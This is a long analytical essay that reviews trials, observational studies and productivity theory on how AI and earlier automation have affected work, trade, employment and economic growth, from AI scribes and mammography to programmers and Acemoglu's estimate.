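In 2014 eBay introduced its own machine translation for Spanish-speaking shoppers in Latin America, so that they could search American sellers' listings in Spanish. Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu, in *Does machine translation affect international trade?*, used the change as a natural experiment. They compared growth in exports to the affected countries with growth in exports elsewhere, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if exports to the affected countries rose from 100 to 115 while exports elsewhere rose from 100 to 104, the estimated effect of translation would be the extra 11 points. This estimate is valid only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without the new system.

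Translation raised exports on the platform by 10.9 per cent, according to the estimate published in 2019. Some accounts still quote the 17.5 per cent estimate from the 2018 working paper. Brynjolfsson told SciTechDaily that, for the goods in the study, the increase was equivalent to making the world 26 per cent smaller. Exports rose more for products with longer titles, where shoppers had more to translate, so an unrelated event in Latin America is less likely to have caused the increase.

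The eBay study is probably the best evidence that any of the older language technologies raised sales, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. NBER's *AI Improves Translation, Facilitates International Trade* points out that eBay could easily add the translation system to its business. Buyers and sellers could already find each other, pay and ship goods, and language was the remaining obstacle. The study covers sales on only one website, though. Some buyers may have switched from a local shop or another importer, so total trade could have risen by less than eBay's exports did.

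### Doctors' notes

The first randomised trials of AI scribes, which draft doctors' notes, appeared in late 2025. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use its rival Nabla, or carry on as before for two months.

Doctors using Nabla cut the time they spent writing notes by 9.5 per cent relative to the control group (95 per cent confidence interval 1.8 to 17.2 per cent). Doctors using DAX cut it by 1.7 per cent, with an interval from a 9.4 per cent saving to a 5.9 per cent increase. The intervals largely overlap, so the trial is weak evidence that Nabla is the better product. HealthDay's *Background AI Scribe Can Help Doctors During Patient Visits* reports that doctors using Nabla saved 41 seconds a note, but the control group also became 18 seconds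 faster. The 23-second difference would save a doctor who sees 20 patients a day less than eight minutes.

Doctors used the scribes in only about 30 per cent of visits. If Nabla had no effect on the other notes, it cut the time spent on the notes it drafted by about a third. But doctors may have turned it on for the visits where they expected it to help, so using it for every visit might not save a third of all note-writing time. Doctors in both scribe groups reported less exhaustion than the control group, although the result for Nabla was not quite statistically significant. They also said clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", so they still had to check the drafts.

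*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a second trial, which ran for 24 weeks with 66 practitioners at the University of Wisconsin. Documentation time fell by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day. Practitioners became less exhausted, but their professional fulfilment did not rise significantly, according to Consultant360. The software company did not fund the study.

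In *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (April 2026), a much larger but non-randomised study, Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic medical centres, of whom 1,809 received a scribe. Using difference-in-differences, they found that adopters spent 16 minutes less on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient care (interval 13.7 to 18.3). TechTarget noted that some people had claimed savings of about an hour a day. Work outside scheduled hours didn't change significantly. At four of the five centres, clinicians chose whether to take part, so the adopters may have been people who expected to benefit.

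Adopters also saw 0.49 more patients a week (interval 0.17 to 0.81), an increase of 1.7 per cent. Rotenstein and colleagues estimated the additional revenue at $167 per clinician per month at Medicare rates, before subtracting the cost of the software.

Other studies found no increase in the number of patients. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, 2026), observers timed nine clinicians in Singapore through 169 consultations. Documentation fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient, but the total time per patient did not change significantly (13.7 minutes without the scribe and 13.2 with it). With the scribe, clinicians spent 77 per cent of the consultation looking at the patient, up from 70 per cent. *Ambient AI Scribes and Human Scribes Reduce Emergency Physician Documentation Burden* (MGRI Blog, 2026) reported that in American emergency departments, AI scribes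 saved 1.6 minutes per note and human scribes saved 3.3, but neither helped doctors treat more patients per hour. Emergency patients often wait for test results or a bed, and writing notes faster does not shorten those waits.

### Reading mammograms

The largest experiment in this group is the Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned half of its almost 106,000 women to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. For the other half, an AI system sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and marked suspicious areas for them.

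The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI-supported screening as no worse if the confidence interval ruled out an increase of more than 20 per cent, which it narrowly did.

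ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) goes further and says that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12 per cent. The trial doesn't establish that, because a difference of 11 cancers could easily have arisen by chance.

The evidence is stronger that screening found more cancers in the AI group. It detected 338 of that group's 420 cancers (80.5 per cent), compared with 262 of 355 (73.8 per cent) in the control group. In both groups, 98.5 per cent of healthy women correctly received a clear result. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years, so many of the additional cancers would have stayed hidden for longer than that. Finding them early may have saved lives, or some may never have caused harm. Later screening rounds should help to distinguish between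 these possibilities.

Interim results showed that the procedure cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent, a far larger saving than any scribe trial found. The saving was possible because the hospitals stopped asking for a second opinion on most images. The trial used experienced radiologists, one AI system and one type of mammography machine in a single country, so hospitals elsewhere might get different results.

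### Experienced programmers

METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task, and most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude models. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent.

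The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent. An employer who relied on their impressions would have concluded that AI sped up their work when it had slowed it down. But the programmers knew their projects better than almost anyone, which left AI less to contribute, and the tools were much weaker than those of late 2026.

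METR began a follow-up with 57 programmers in August 2025 and described it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* in February 2026. For the ten programmers who returned from the original study, AI cut the time taken by an estimated 18 per cent, with an interval from a 38 per cent saving to a 9 per cent increase. For the new recruits, the estimated saving was 4 per cent, with an interval from a 15 per cent saving to a 9 per cent increase.

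Those estimates are probably too low, because by then many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30 to 50 per cent of those who joined said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. If AI halves the time for half of a programmer's tasks and saves nothing on the rest, but the programmer submits only the second kind, the trial will show no benefit. METR therefore called its new results weak evidence and began redesigning the experiment. Studies of programmers' output at work avoid this problem, but they usually lack random assignment.

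### Simulated cases and real tasks

Results from simulations tend to be more impressive. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* tested scribes in staged primary care visits. Documentation fell from 36.3 to 11.2 per cent of the visit, a reduction of 69 per cent. The trials in working clinics found no reduction close to that size. One likely reason is that staged visits leave out much of what limits the tool in practice. Doctors in the clinics used it in fewer than a third of visits, and many already had templates and other shortcuts. Even in the simulation, visits did not become significantly shorter.

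Microsoft's study of diagnosis, published in *Science* in October 2026, also used simulated cases. A doctor or Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, started with a brief description of a patient, asked questions and ordered tests, and gave a diagnosis. Microsoft AI (October 2026) reported in *Building Medical Superintelligence* that the system correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 per cent for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

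The choice of cases changed the gap from 47 percentage points to 33. The choice of doctors also matters, because a generalist would normally consult a specialist about a baffling patient. In an earlier version of the study, from 2025, physicians had no reference materials and averaged about 20 per cent on the journal's cases.

Such a large gap is strong evidence that the system can reason well from a written case to a diagnosis, but much weaker evidence about what would happen in a hospital. Each simulated patient had a known diagnosis, and answers to questions came promptly and in clear words. Real patients forget things, have several illnesses at once or get better before anyone finds out what was wrong. To learn whether the system improves their health, researchers would have to give it to some doctors and not others and follow the patients, as the Swedish trial did.

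In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, gave six recent models tasks taken from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. On every task, all six models fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent of that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

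On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so Epoch couldn't simply ask them to check each other. This evidence comes from one employer with demanding standards, and another might accept work that Epoch rejected. The grades also don't measure how much time the models save. A draft that scores 82 per cent could save an employee most of a day, or take as long to correct as the dictated letters of 1999.

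### From a task to a firm or an economy

A tool's effect on a worker's total time depends on how much of the job the task takes up and how often the worker uses the tool. A tool that cuts the time for a task by 30 per cent saves 3 per cent of the working day (0.30 × 0.20 × 0.50) if the task fills a fifth of the day and the worker uses the tool for half of that task.

The employer then has to put the saved time to use. Rotenstein and colleagues measured a saving of 16 minutes, or 3.3 per cent of eight hours, and adopters saw 1.7 per cent more patients. If the extra visits took as long as the others, they used roughly half of the saved time. In Singapore the time went to patients already in the room, who may have been better off even though the clinic's output, measured in visits, stayed the same. A few minutes scattered across a day may be too short for another appointment, and the remaining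 tasks can delay everything else.

A firm's gain can also come at another firm's expense. If an American seller on eBay takes a customer from a shop in Mexico, the seller's exports rise by the full price of the goods, but the world economy gains only the difference in cost or quality. An experiment that compares two groups of sellers or workers doesn't usually follow the people outside both groups who lose business.

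Trials can also underestimate a technology if the rest of the organisation stays the same. A clinic that keeps 20-minute appointments cannot find out whether 15 minutes would be enough with scribes. If the Swedish hospitals had kept two radiologists for every image, they might have found more cancers but would have saved hardly any reading time.

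## What happened to jobs and markets after deployment

Once a technology is on sale, employers can reorganise work around it, and records of jobs, pay and sales will reflect those changes. But the records have no control group. If an occupation shrinks after a new tool arrives, researchers have to estimate how many people it would have employed without the tool, and their conclusion about the tool's effect on jobs can depend heavily on that estimate.

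### Radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people "should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning (the use of large neural networks) would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten, according to Inside Story. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on stage objected. Gans distinguishes Hinton's prediction about machines from his advice about training.

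The advice was bad. American hospitals offered 1,208 training posts in diagnostic radiology in 2025, a record at the time (Works in Progress, *AI isn't replacing radiologists*). In 2026 they offered 1,241 and filled 97.6 per cent of them (Synthesis Health, *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?*, 2026). The number of working radiologists grew by about 10 per cent in ten years (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, 2026). Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and employers were advertising 7,469 posts in May 2026. Works in Progress put the rise in pay since 2015 at 48 per cent, but consumer prices rose by about a third, so the real gain was roughly a tenth.

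Hinton's prediction about machines is harder to judge. By 2017 a program called CheXNet could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. American regulators have since cleared more than 700 radiology programs, most of which look for one condition in one type of image. Hinton later said he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. Even with that narrower meaning, he was right about many single findings but not about the full range of images a radiologist reads.

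Many programs are also less accurate outside the hospital where their developers trained them, by as much as 20 percentage points. Hospitals may still buy software that doesn't help, as they did with an older product, computer-aided detection for mammograms. Regulators approved it in 1998, Medicare paid radiologists $7 extra to use it, and by 2010 they were using it on about 74 per cent of American mammograms. In a study of 43 clinics, the seven that adopted it carried out 20 per cent more biopsies but did not find more cancer. The Swedish screening trial had much better results with a modern system.

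Law and insurance also protect radiologists' jobs. Medicare and Medicaid pay for reading a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final interpretation, and some malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* reports that the head of New York's public hospitals believes AI could replace many radiologists now, but argues against his view. If he is right, some of the demand for radiologists depends on rules that governments could change.

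Radiologists at three hospitals spent only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images in 2012. A reader of the Works in Progress article objected that the rest included teaching, surgical procedures and meals, so the share would be higher for a radiologist who mainly reads scans.

Demand for scans has also grown quickly. American practices performed 31 per cent more examinations in early 2024 than in early 2018, according to a study cited in Marit Health's *Radiology shortage AI was supposed to prevent*. Works in Progress argues that faster reading creates demand, because doctors order more scans when results come back sooner. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, productivity rose by 98 per cent for CT scans and 27 per cent for plain X-rays. Imaging per insured American rose by 60 per cent from 2000 to 2008.

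Whether this creates or destroys work depends on whether demand for scans grows faster than output per worker. If those figures applied to every hospital, the work needed for X-rays would have risen by about a quarter (1.60 ÷ 1.27 = 1.26), while the work needed for CT scans would have fallen by about a fifth (1.60 ÷ 1.98 = 0.81). CT use grew faster than other imaging, so the fall was probably smaller or didn't happen. But a program that made radiologists five times as fast would reduce their numbers unless doctors ordered five times as many scans.

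About half of American radiologists use AI. In a 2025 survey, only 19 per cent of those who had begun testing or using it reported a high degree of success. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) found that the programs still needed extensive checking and were not easing workloads. Radiologists have kept their jobs, but because the software saves them little time, this is weak evidence about what would happen if it saved them a lot.

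### Driverless cars

Companies made confident forecasts about driverless cars between 2015 and 2020, with dates that make them easy to check.

| Forecast | What had happened by the date |
|---|---|
| Elon Musk of Tesla, December 2015: complete autonomy in about two years | End of 2017: Tesla's cars still needed an attentive driver |
| Ford, August 2016: driverless cars in large-scale ride services in 2021 | End of 2021: no such service, and Ford closed its driverless venture the next year |
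| John Zimmer of Lyft, September 2016: most Lyft rides in driverless cars within five years | September 2021: people drove nearly all of them |
| Elon Musk, April 2019: more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | End of 2020: none |

Many observers gave up on self-driving cars. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and Uber sold its driverless unit in 2020. In October 2022 Bloomberg Businessweek declared that self-driving cars were "going nowhere" after $100 billion of investment. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in 2024.

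Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and kept expanding. By September 2026 it served 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it announced almost 250 square miles of new coverage in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

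California's regulator publishes the most reliable figures. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). In May 2024, Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week nationwide. Anyone who concluded in 2022 that driverless cars would never work as a paid service judged too early.

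The economic effect is still tiny. Waymo gives about 51,000 rides a day in California. If the state's 39 million people average two car journeys a day, Waymo provides about 0.07 per cent of them. If a taxi driver completes 20 rides a day, Waymo does the work of roughly 2,500 drivers. Even if its share of journeys doubled every year, it would take more than seven years to reach a tenth.

Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. Human taxi drivers also cover many empty miles, but those miles limit how much each car can earn. Herger (2026) noted in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* that Waymo doesn't publish the size of its fleets. Without that information, outsiders can't work out what a ride costs the company. Zimmer's forecast that most Lyft rides would be driverless by 2021 is already five years overdue. It is too soon to say whether the forecasters of 2016 were also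 wrong about how far the technology would eventually spread.

### Translators and medical transcriptionists

Some people did lose work to machine translation. In *Lost in translation*, Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google Translate became a phone app in 2010. They found that translator employment did worse where people took up Google Translate more. Demand for workers who knew Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French or German also weakened.

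Places that use Google Translate heavily may differ in other ways, such as having more immigrants. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore also used an instrumental variable, something that affects use of the app but has no other connection with translators' jobs. Both this method and their placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none, supported the result.

By 2023 there were about 28,000 fewer translator jobs than there would otherwise have been, according to Frey in *AI and the Need for Translations and Foreign Language Skills*. That is a large loss for an occupation with fewer than 100,000 people, but only about 0.02 per cent of American employment. Most of these jobs were never created, so a count of layoffs would have missed them. Frey adds that the American translation industry's revenue grew from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021. But prices rose by about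 18 per cent over those years, so revenue fell by about 6 per cent in real terms.

The decline has since become easier to see. Translators' share of American employment is almost 20 per cent below its peak, according to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, and their pay has fallen relative to other workers'. But ALPAC counted at most 5,000 translators in 1966, and the United States now has more than ten times that many translators and interpreters. Employment grew for decades while machine translation was poor and began to suffer only when the technology became good.

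The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 105,000 medical transcriptionists, who type up doctors' recorded notes, in 2008 and projected 11 per cent growth by 2018. Instead, their number fell to fewer than 60,000. Speech recognition was one cause, because editors could correct its drafts faster than typists could type the notes. Hospitals also sent work abroad and bought electronic record systems in which doctors entered notes themselves. National job counts can't separate these causes, but the bureau underestimated their combined effect.

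### Programmers

Programming is the occupation where the newest AI tools have spread furthest, and it leaves detailed records. In June 2025 the technology chief of a medium-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and found that monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

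AI probably caused only part of that increase. He and colleagues estimated a 46 per cent gain from adopting and continuing to use AI when they compared developers with co-workers in the same months. Two other methods gave average gains of about 14 and 18 per cent, neither clearly distinguishable from zero. They argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Unlike the programmers in METR's randomised trial, the developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. The company was unusually favourable to AI and set no limit on spending.

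With more code to review, each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent. Many of the remaining reviews were approvals without comment. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes than before, but some faults take years to appear. Spending on one AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

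Using AI to review code as well doesn't seem to have solved the problem. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI for reviewing did not report less difficulty with the volume of code. Interviews suggested that some had turned to AI because they already had too much to review, so the survey can't show that the tools were useless.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked the extra work closer to the finished product. Using records of more than 100,000 people on the code-sharing site GitHub, the study matched developers who adopted AI with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of AI tools, from those that complete lines of code to agents that work alone.

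| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Lines of code are a poor measure of value, since a good programmer often solves a problem by deleting code. The gains also shrink steadily at later stages, where people still have to check, combine and publish the work. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next, which is low enough that more of one can do little to replace the other.

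Suppose the two matter equally, and call machine-written work M and human effort H. With an elasticity of 0.25, final output is

(½M⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If machine-written work grows to 2.8 times its starting level and work in the human stages stays the same, output rises only 24%. Even unlimited machine-written work would raise output only 26%. To get past that limit, AI would have to take over some of the human stages, which newer agents have begun to do.

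Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. More new apps appeared from mid-2025, but total use of newly launched apps did not increase. The new apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them. Neither the marketplaces nor GitHub's public records cover most of the software that companies write for themselves, so a program that saves one office several hours a week would not appear in these results.

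### Users and revenue

Generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, reached 53 per cent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Stanford University's AI Index for 2026. By mid-2025, 46 per cent of American adults in one survey used language models at work, according to *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). *Agentic Much?* (2026) found signs of coding agents in roughly 16 to 23 per cent of 129,134 GitHub projects, although such tools had become common only in 2025.

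The comparison with older technologies makes AI adoption look more impressive than it was, because households had to buy a computer and later an internet connection, while anyone who already had both could try a chatbot for free. Adoption surveys also count a person who asks one question a month the same as a programmer who uses AI all day.

Revenue is a stricter test because it counts only what customers pay for. OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025 and spent roughly $8 billion more cash than it received. Both its sales and its losses have grown since. AI companies spend heavily on training future models, so a loss doesn't mean that customers get little from the product. But it does mean that today's prices may not cover the full cost of the service, and some customers might stop using it if they had to pay that cost.

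Much of the benefit goes to people who pay nothing. The AI Index put the value of generative AI to American consumers at $172 billion a year by early 2026, based on how much money people said they would want to give it up. Their answers are rough because most people have never had to price a free service. Even if the true figure were a quarter as large, it would be more than three times OpenAI's worldwide revenue for 2025.

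### White-collar hiring

The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict, according to a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour research group, and RAISE US. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reported that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that employers had mostly stopped hiring rather than dismissed workers. They suspect AI but also mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

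The size of the gap depends on which growth trend researchers choose. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist, extended the growth of 2015 to 2019 and estimated a gap of about 3 million jobs for a similar group of industries. Assuming growth 0.7 percentage points a year faster for seven years raises the expected number of jobs by about 5 per cent. In a group of 32 million workers, that is 1.6 million jobs, slightly more than the whole gap in the November report.

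The timing also weakens the case that AI caused the decline in employment. Employment in these industries peaked in November 2022, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of that month, so something else must have started the decline. The industries' output kept growing as their workforces shrank. That could be because AI was doing some of the work, or because companies had hired more people than they needed in 2021.

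Using payroll records up to September 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 per cent relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of experienced workers stayed stable. The comparison controls for shocks that affect a whole firm, so higher interest rates are a less likely explanation. The result also held when they excluded technology companies.

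*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI were initially 5 percentage points less likely to have a job and earned 13 per cent less, partly because they took jobs in lower-paying industries. In *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* (2026), Phil Hill considers this stronger evidence of AI's influence, but points out that technology companies were also correcting their earlier over-hiring. That correction would have hurt computing graduates even if AI had not improved.

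*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), written for the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations and found no detectable effect on employment, but real wage growth was 6.7 per cent lower where people used AI heavily. Its employment result may differ from that of Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly because it covers workers of all ages. If 22- to 25-year-olds make up a tenth of an occupation, a 16 per cent fall in their number reduces the total by only 1.6 per cent, which is easy to miss. The results on pay are harder to reconcile, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers had mostly adjusted the number of jobs rather than pay.

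These losses are much smaller than the halving of entry-level office jobs that Dario Amodei warned of, though his longest deadline is May 2030.

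## Productivity statistics and the theory behind them

A technology that improves production across an economy should eventually make labour productivity (output per hour of work) grow faster. In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American labour productivity had grown by about 2.8 per cent a year from the late 1940s to 1973, but only about half as fast since then, even though companies had been buying computers. Economists called this the productivity paradox.

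### The revival of the 1990s and the slowdown after 2004

Part of the explanation was that the country didn't yet have many computers. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve, calculated in 1994 that computing equipment made up only about 2 per cent of the capital stock. With so small a share, even very profitable equipment could add little to national growth.

Productivity growth then rose by about one percentage point between the first and second halves of the 1990s. In 2000, Oliner and Sichel credited computing with about two-thirds of the increase. Most of computing's contribution came from companies in many industries using more computers, software and communications equipment, and the rest from manufacturers becoming better at making computers and chips.

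Economists can miss such a change while it is happening. In 1998 Paul Krugman predicted that by about 2005 the internet's effect on the economy would prove "no greater than the fax machine's". Smith (2026) points out in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* that the productivity boom was already well under way when Krugman wrote this.

The boom ended around 2004, when growth fell back to roughly 1.5 per cent. The financial crisis came four years later, so it can't have started the slowdown. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, puts average growth at 2.3 per cent a year from 1947 to 2007 and 1.6 per cent since. Output per hour doubles in about 30 years at the earlier rate and about 44 years at the later one.

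Robert Gordon, an economic historian of American growth, thinks most of the economic benefit computing could offer came in the 1990s. He compares periods by their growth in total factor productivity, which takes account of capital as well as labour.

| Period | Growth in total factor productivity per year |
|---|---|
| 1920–1970 | 1.89% |
| 1970–1994 | 0.57% |
| 1994–2004 | 1.03% |
| 2004–2014 | 0.40% |

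Gordon argues that electricity, motor vehicles and running water changed nearly every part of life, while computers mainly changed communication, entertainment and office work. By about 2004 most offices had replaced their typewriters and paper files with networked computers, a change they could make only once. His figures are good evidence that computing has so far done less for growth than the inventions before it. But they can't measure how much any one invention contributed, because total factor productivity includes everything that labour and capital don't explain, such as new roads and better management.

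Some economists reply that the statistics leave out the value of free services such as search engines and online maps. In 2017 Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago tested this idea by estimating the output lost to the productivity slowdown, which was around $3 trillion a year. Even the largest estimates he found of the value of free digital services were less than a third of that amount. The statistics do leave out some benefits of computing, but not enough to account for the slowdown.

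Gordon has a $400 bet with Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford economist who studied eBay's translations, according to Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025). Brynjolfsson wins if American productivity growth averages more than 1.8 per cent a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029.

### Why electric motors took forty years

Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, responded to Solow in 1990 by describing the history of factory electricity. Thomas Edison opened his first American power stations in the early 1880s. In 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not raise manufacturing productivity much until the 1920s.

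A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long shafts under the ceilings. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. All the shafts had to turn even if only one machine was in use. Owners built factories several storeys high to keep the shafts short, and put the machines that needed the most power near the engine, wherever they came in the sequence of production.

At first, manufacturers replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved a little fuel. The large gain came when they gave each machine its own motor. Workers could then switch machines off separately, and managers could arrange them in the order materials moved through the factory. Manufacturers could also use single-storey buildings, which were cheaper to put up and left room for overhead cranes.

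Most of these savings required a new building, and an owner whose old factory still made money had little reason to abandon it. Electricity also remained expensive until the First World War, when its real price fell, and few engineers and architects knew how to design for it. David estimated that the spread of motors accounted for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee in June that electricity made a different kind of factory possible, but that manufacturers had to be willing to redesign their factories.

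David's history explains how a valuable technology can take decades to show up in productivity statistics, but it can also serve as an excuse for a disappointing product. A maker of virtual reality headsets could say that its technology, like the electric motor, needs time. That excuse is more believable if customers use more of the technology every year and reorganise their work around it. Factory owners did so between 1900 and 1920, when electric motors' share of power rose from under 5 per cent to about half, whereas most owners of voice assistants kept using them for music and timers.

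### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can also make productivity look worse before it looks better. Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a week. For a year, the firm moves five of them to redesigning the work and training their colleagues. Output falls to 95 units a week, and statisticians record a 5 per cent fall in productivity because they don't count the new methods as output. The five then return to their old jobs, and the better methods allow all 100 workers to make 110 units a week. Measured productivity rises by almost 16 per cent from its low point, although the true gain is 10 per cent.

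Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson called this pattern the productivity J-curve, because a graph of measured productivity dips and then climbs like the letter J. In 2021 they estimated that counting the unmeasured investment connected with computers and software would put total factor productivity at the end of 2017 15.9 per cent above the official figure. They inferred the size of that investment from the stock market value of companies that used a lot of computing. If investors overvalue such companies, the method overstates the investment.

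The J-curve applies only to spending that statisticians leave out, such as training and redesign. Data centre construction, by contrast, appears in the national accounts straight away. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, put the capital spending commitments of the main AI firms at roughly $300 billion in 2025 and noted that the boom was already raising the price of memory chips. The costs of building AI have therefore reached the statistics before most of its benefits. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) found a minimal effect on total productivity, which it described as normal while adoption was low and complementary investment was still to come.

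### What a saving on one task is worth

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved a theorem that lets economists estimate what a better tool is worth to a whole economy. The gain in total productivity is roughly the task's share of all costs multiplied by the proportional saving on it. Suppose an economy spends $100 billion to produce everything it makes, and $1 billion of that goes on processing invoices. A program that halves the cost of invoices saves $0.5 billion. The economy can make the same things for $99.5 billion, so productivity rises by about 0.5 per cent:

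0.01 × 0.50 = 0.005.

A task's share of output limits the gain from automating it, however good the program is. A perfect invoice program that cost nothing to run would add only about 1 per cent to output. Translation made up around 0.003 per cent of American output in 1966, so automating it could never have produced a visible saving. For the same reason, XCON could serve Digital very well without showing up in national figures.

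Economists can calculate the share from a product's sales, including sales to other firms, so the rule covers inputs such as electricity that many industries buy. It holds exactly only for small changes in an economy where prices reflect costs. It also values savings on what people already do. Better translation brought eBay sellers customers they would not otherwise have reached, and a calculation based on the old cost of translation would leave out the benefit from this new trade.

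### Acemoglu's estimate and the replies to it

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied Hulten's rule to AI in a working paper of April 2024, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He took about 20 per cent of work, by value, as exposed to AI and assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 per cent of that within ten years. Early experiments suggested a saving of 27 per cent on labour costs, and labour made up about 57 per cent of the cost of the tasks. Multiplying these figures gives

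0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007.

Total factor productivity would therefore rise by about 0.7 per cent over the decade, or 0.07 per cent a year. Acemoglu lowered the figure to less than 0.55 per cent because the experiments had tested tasks with clear measures of success, while many other tasks depend on context and lack such measures.

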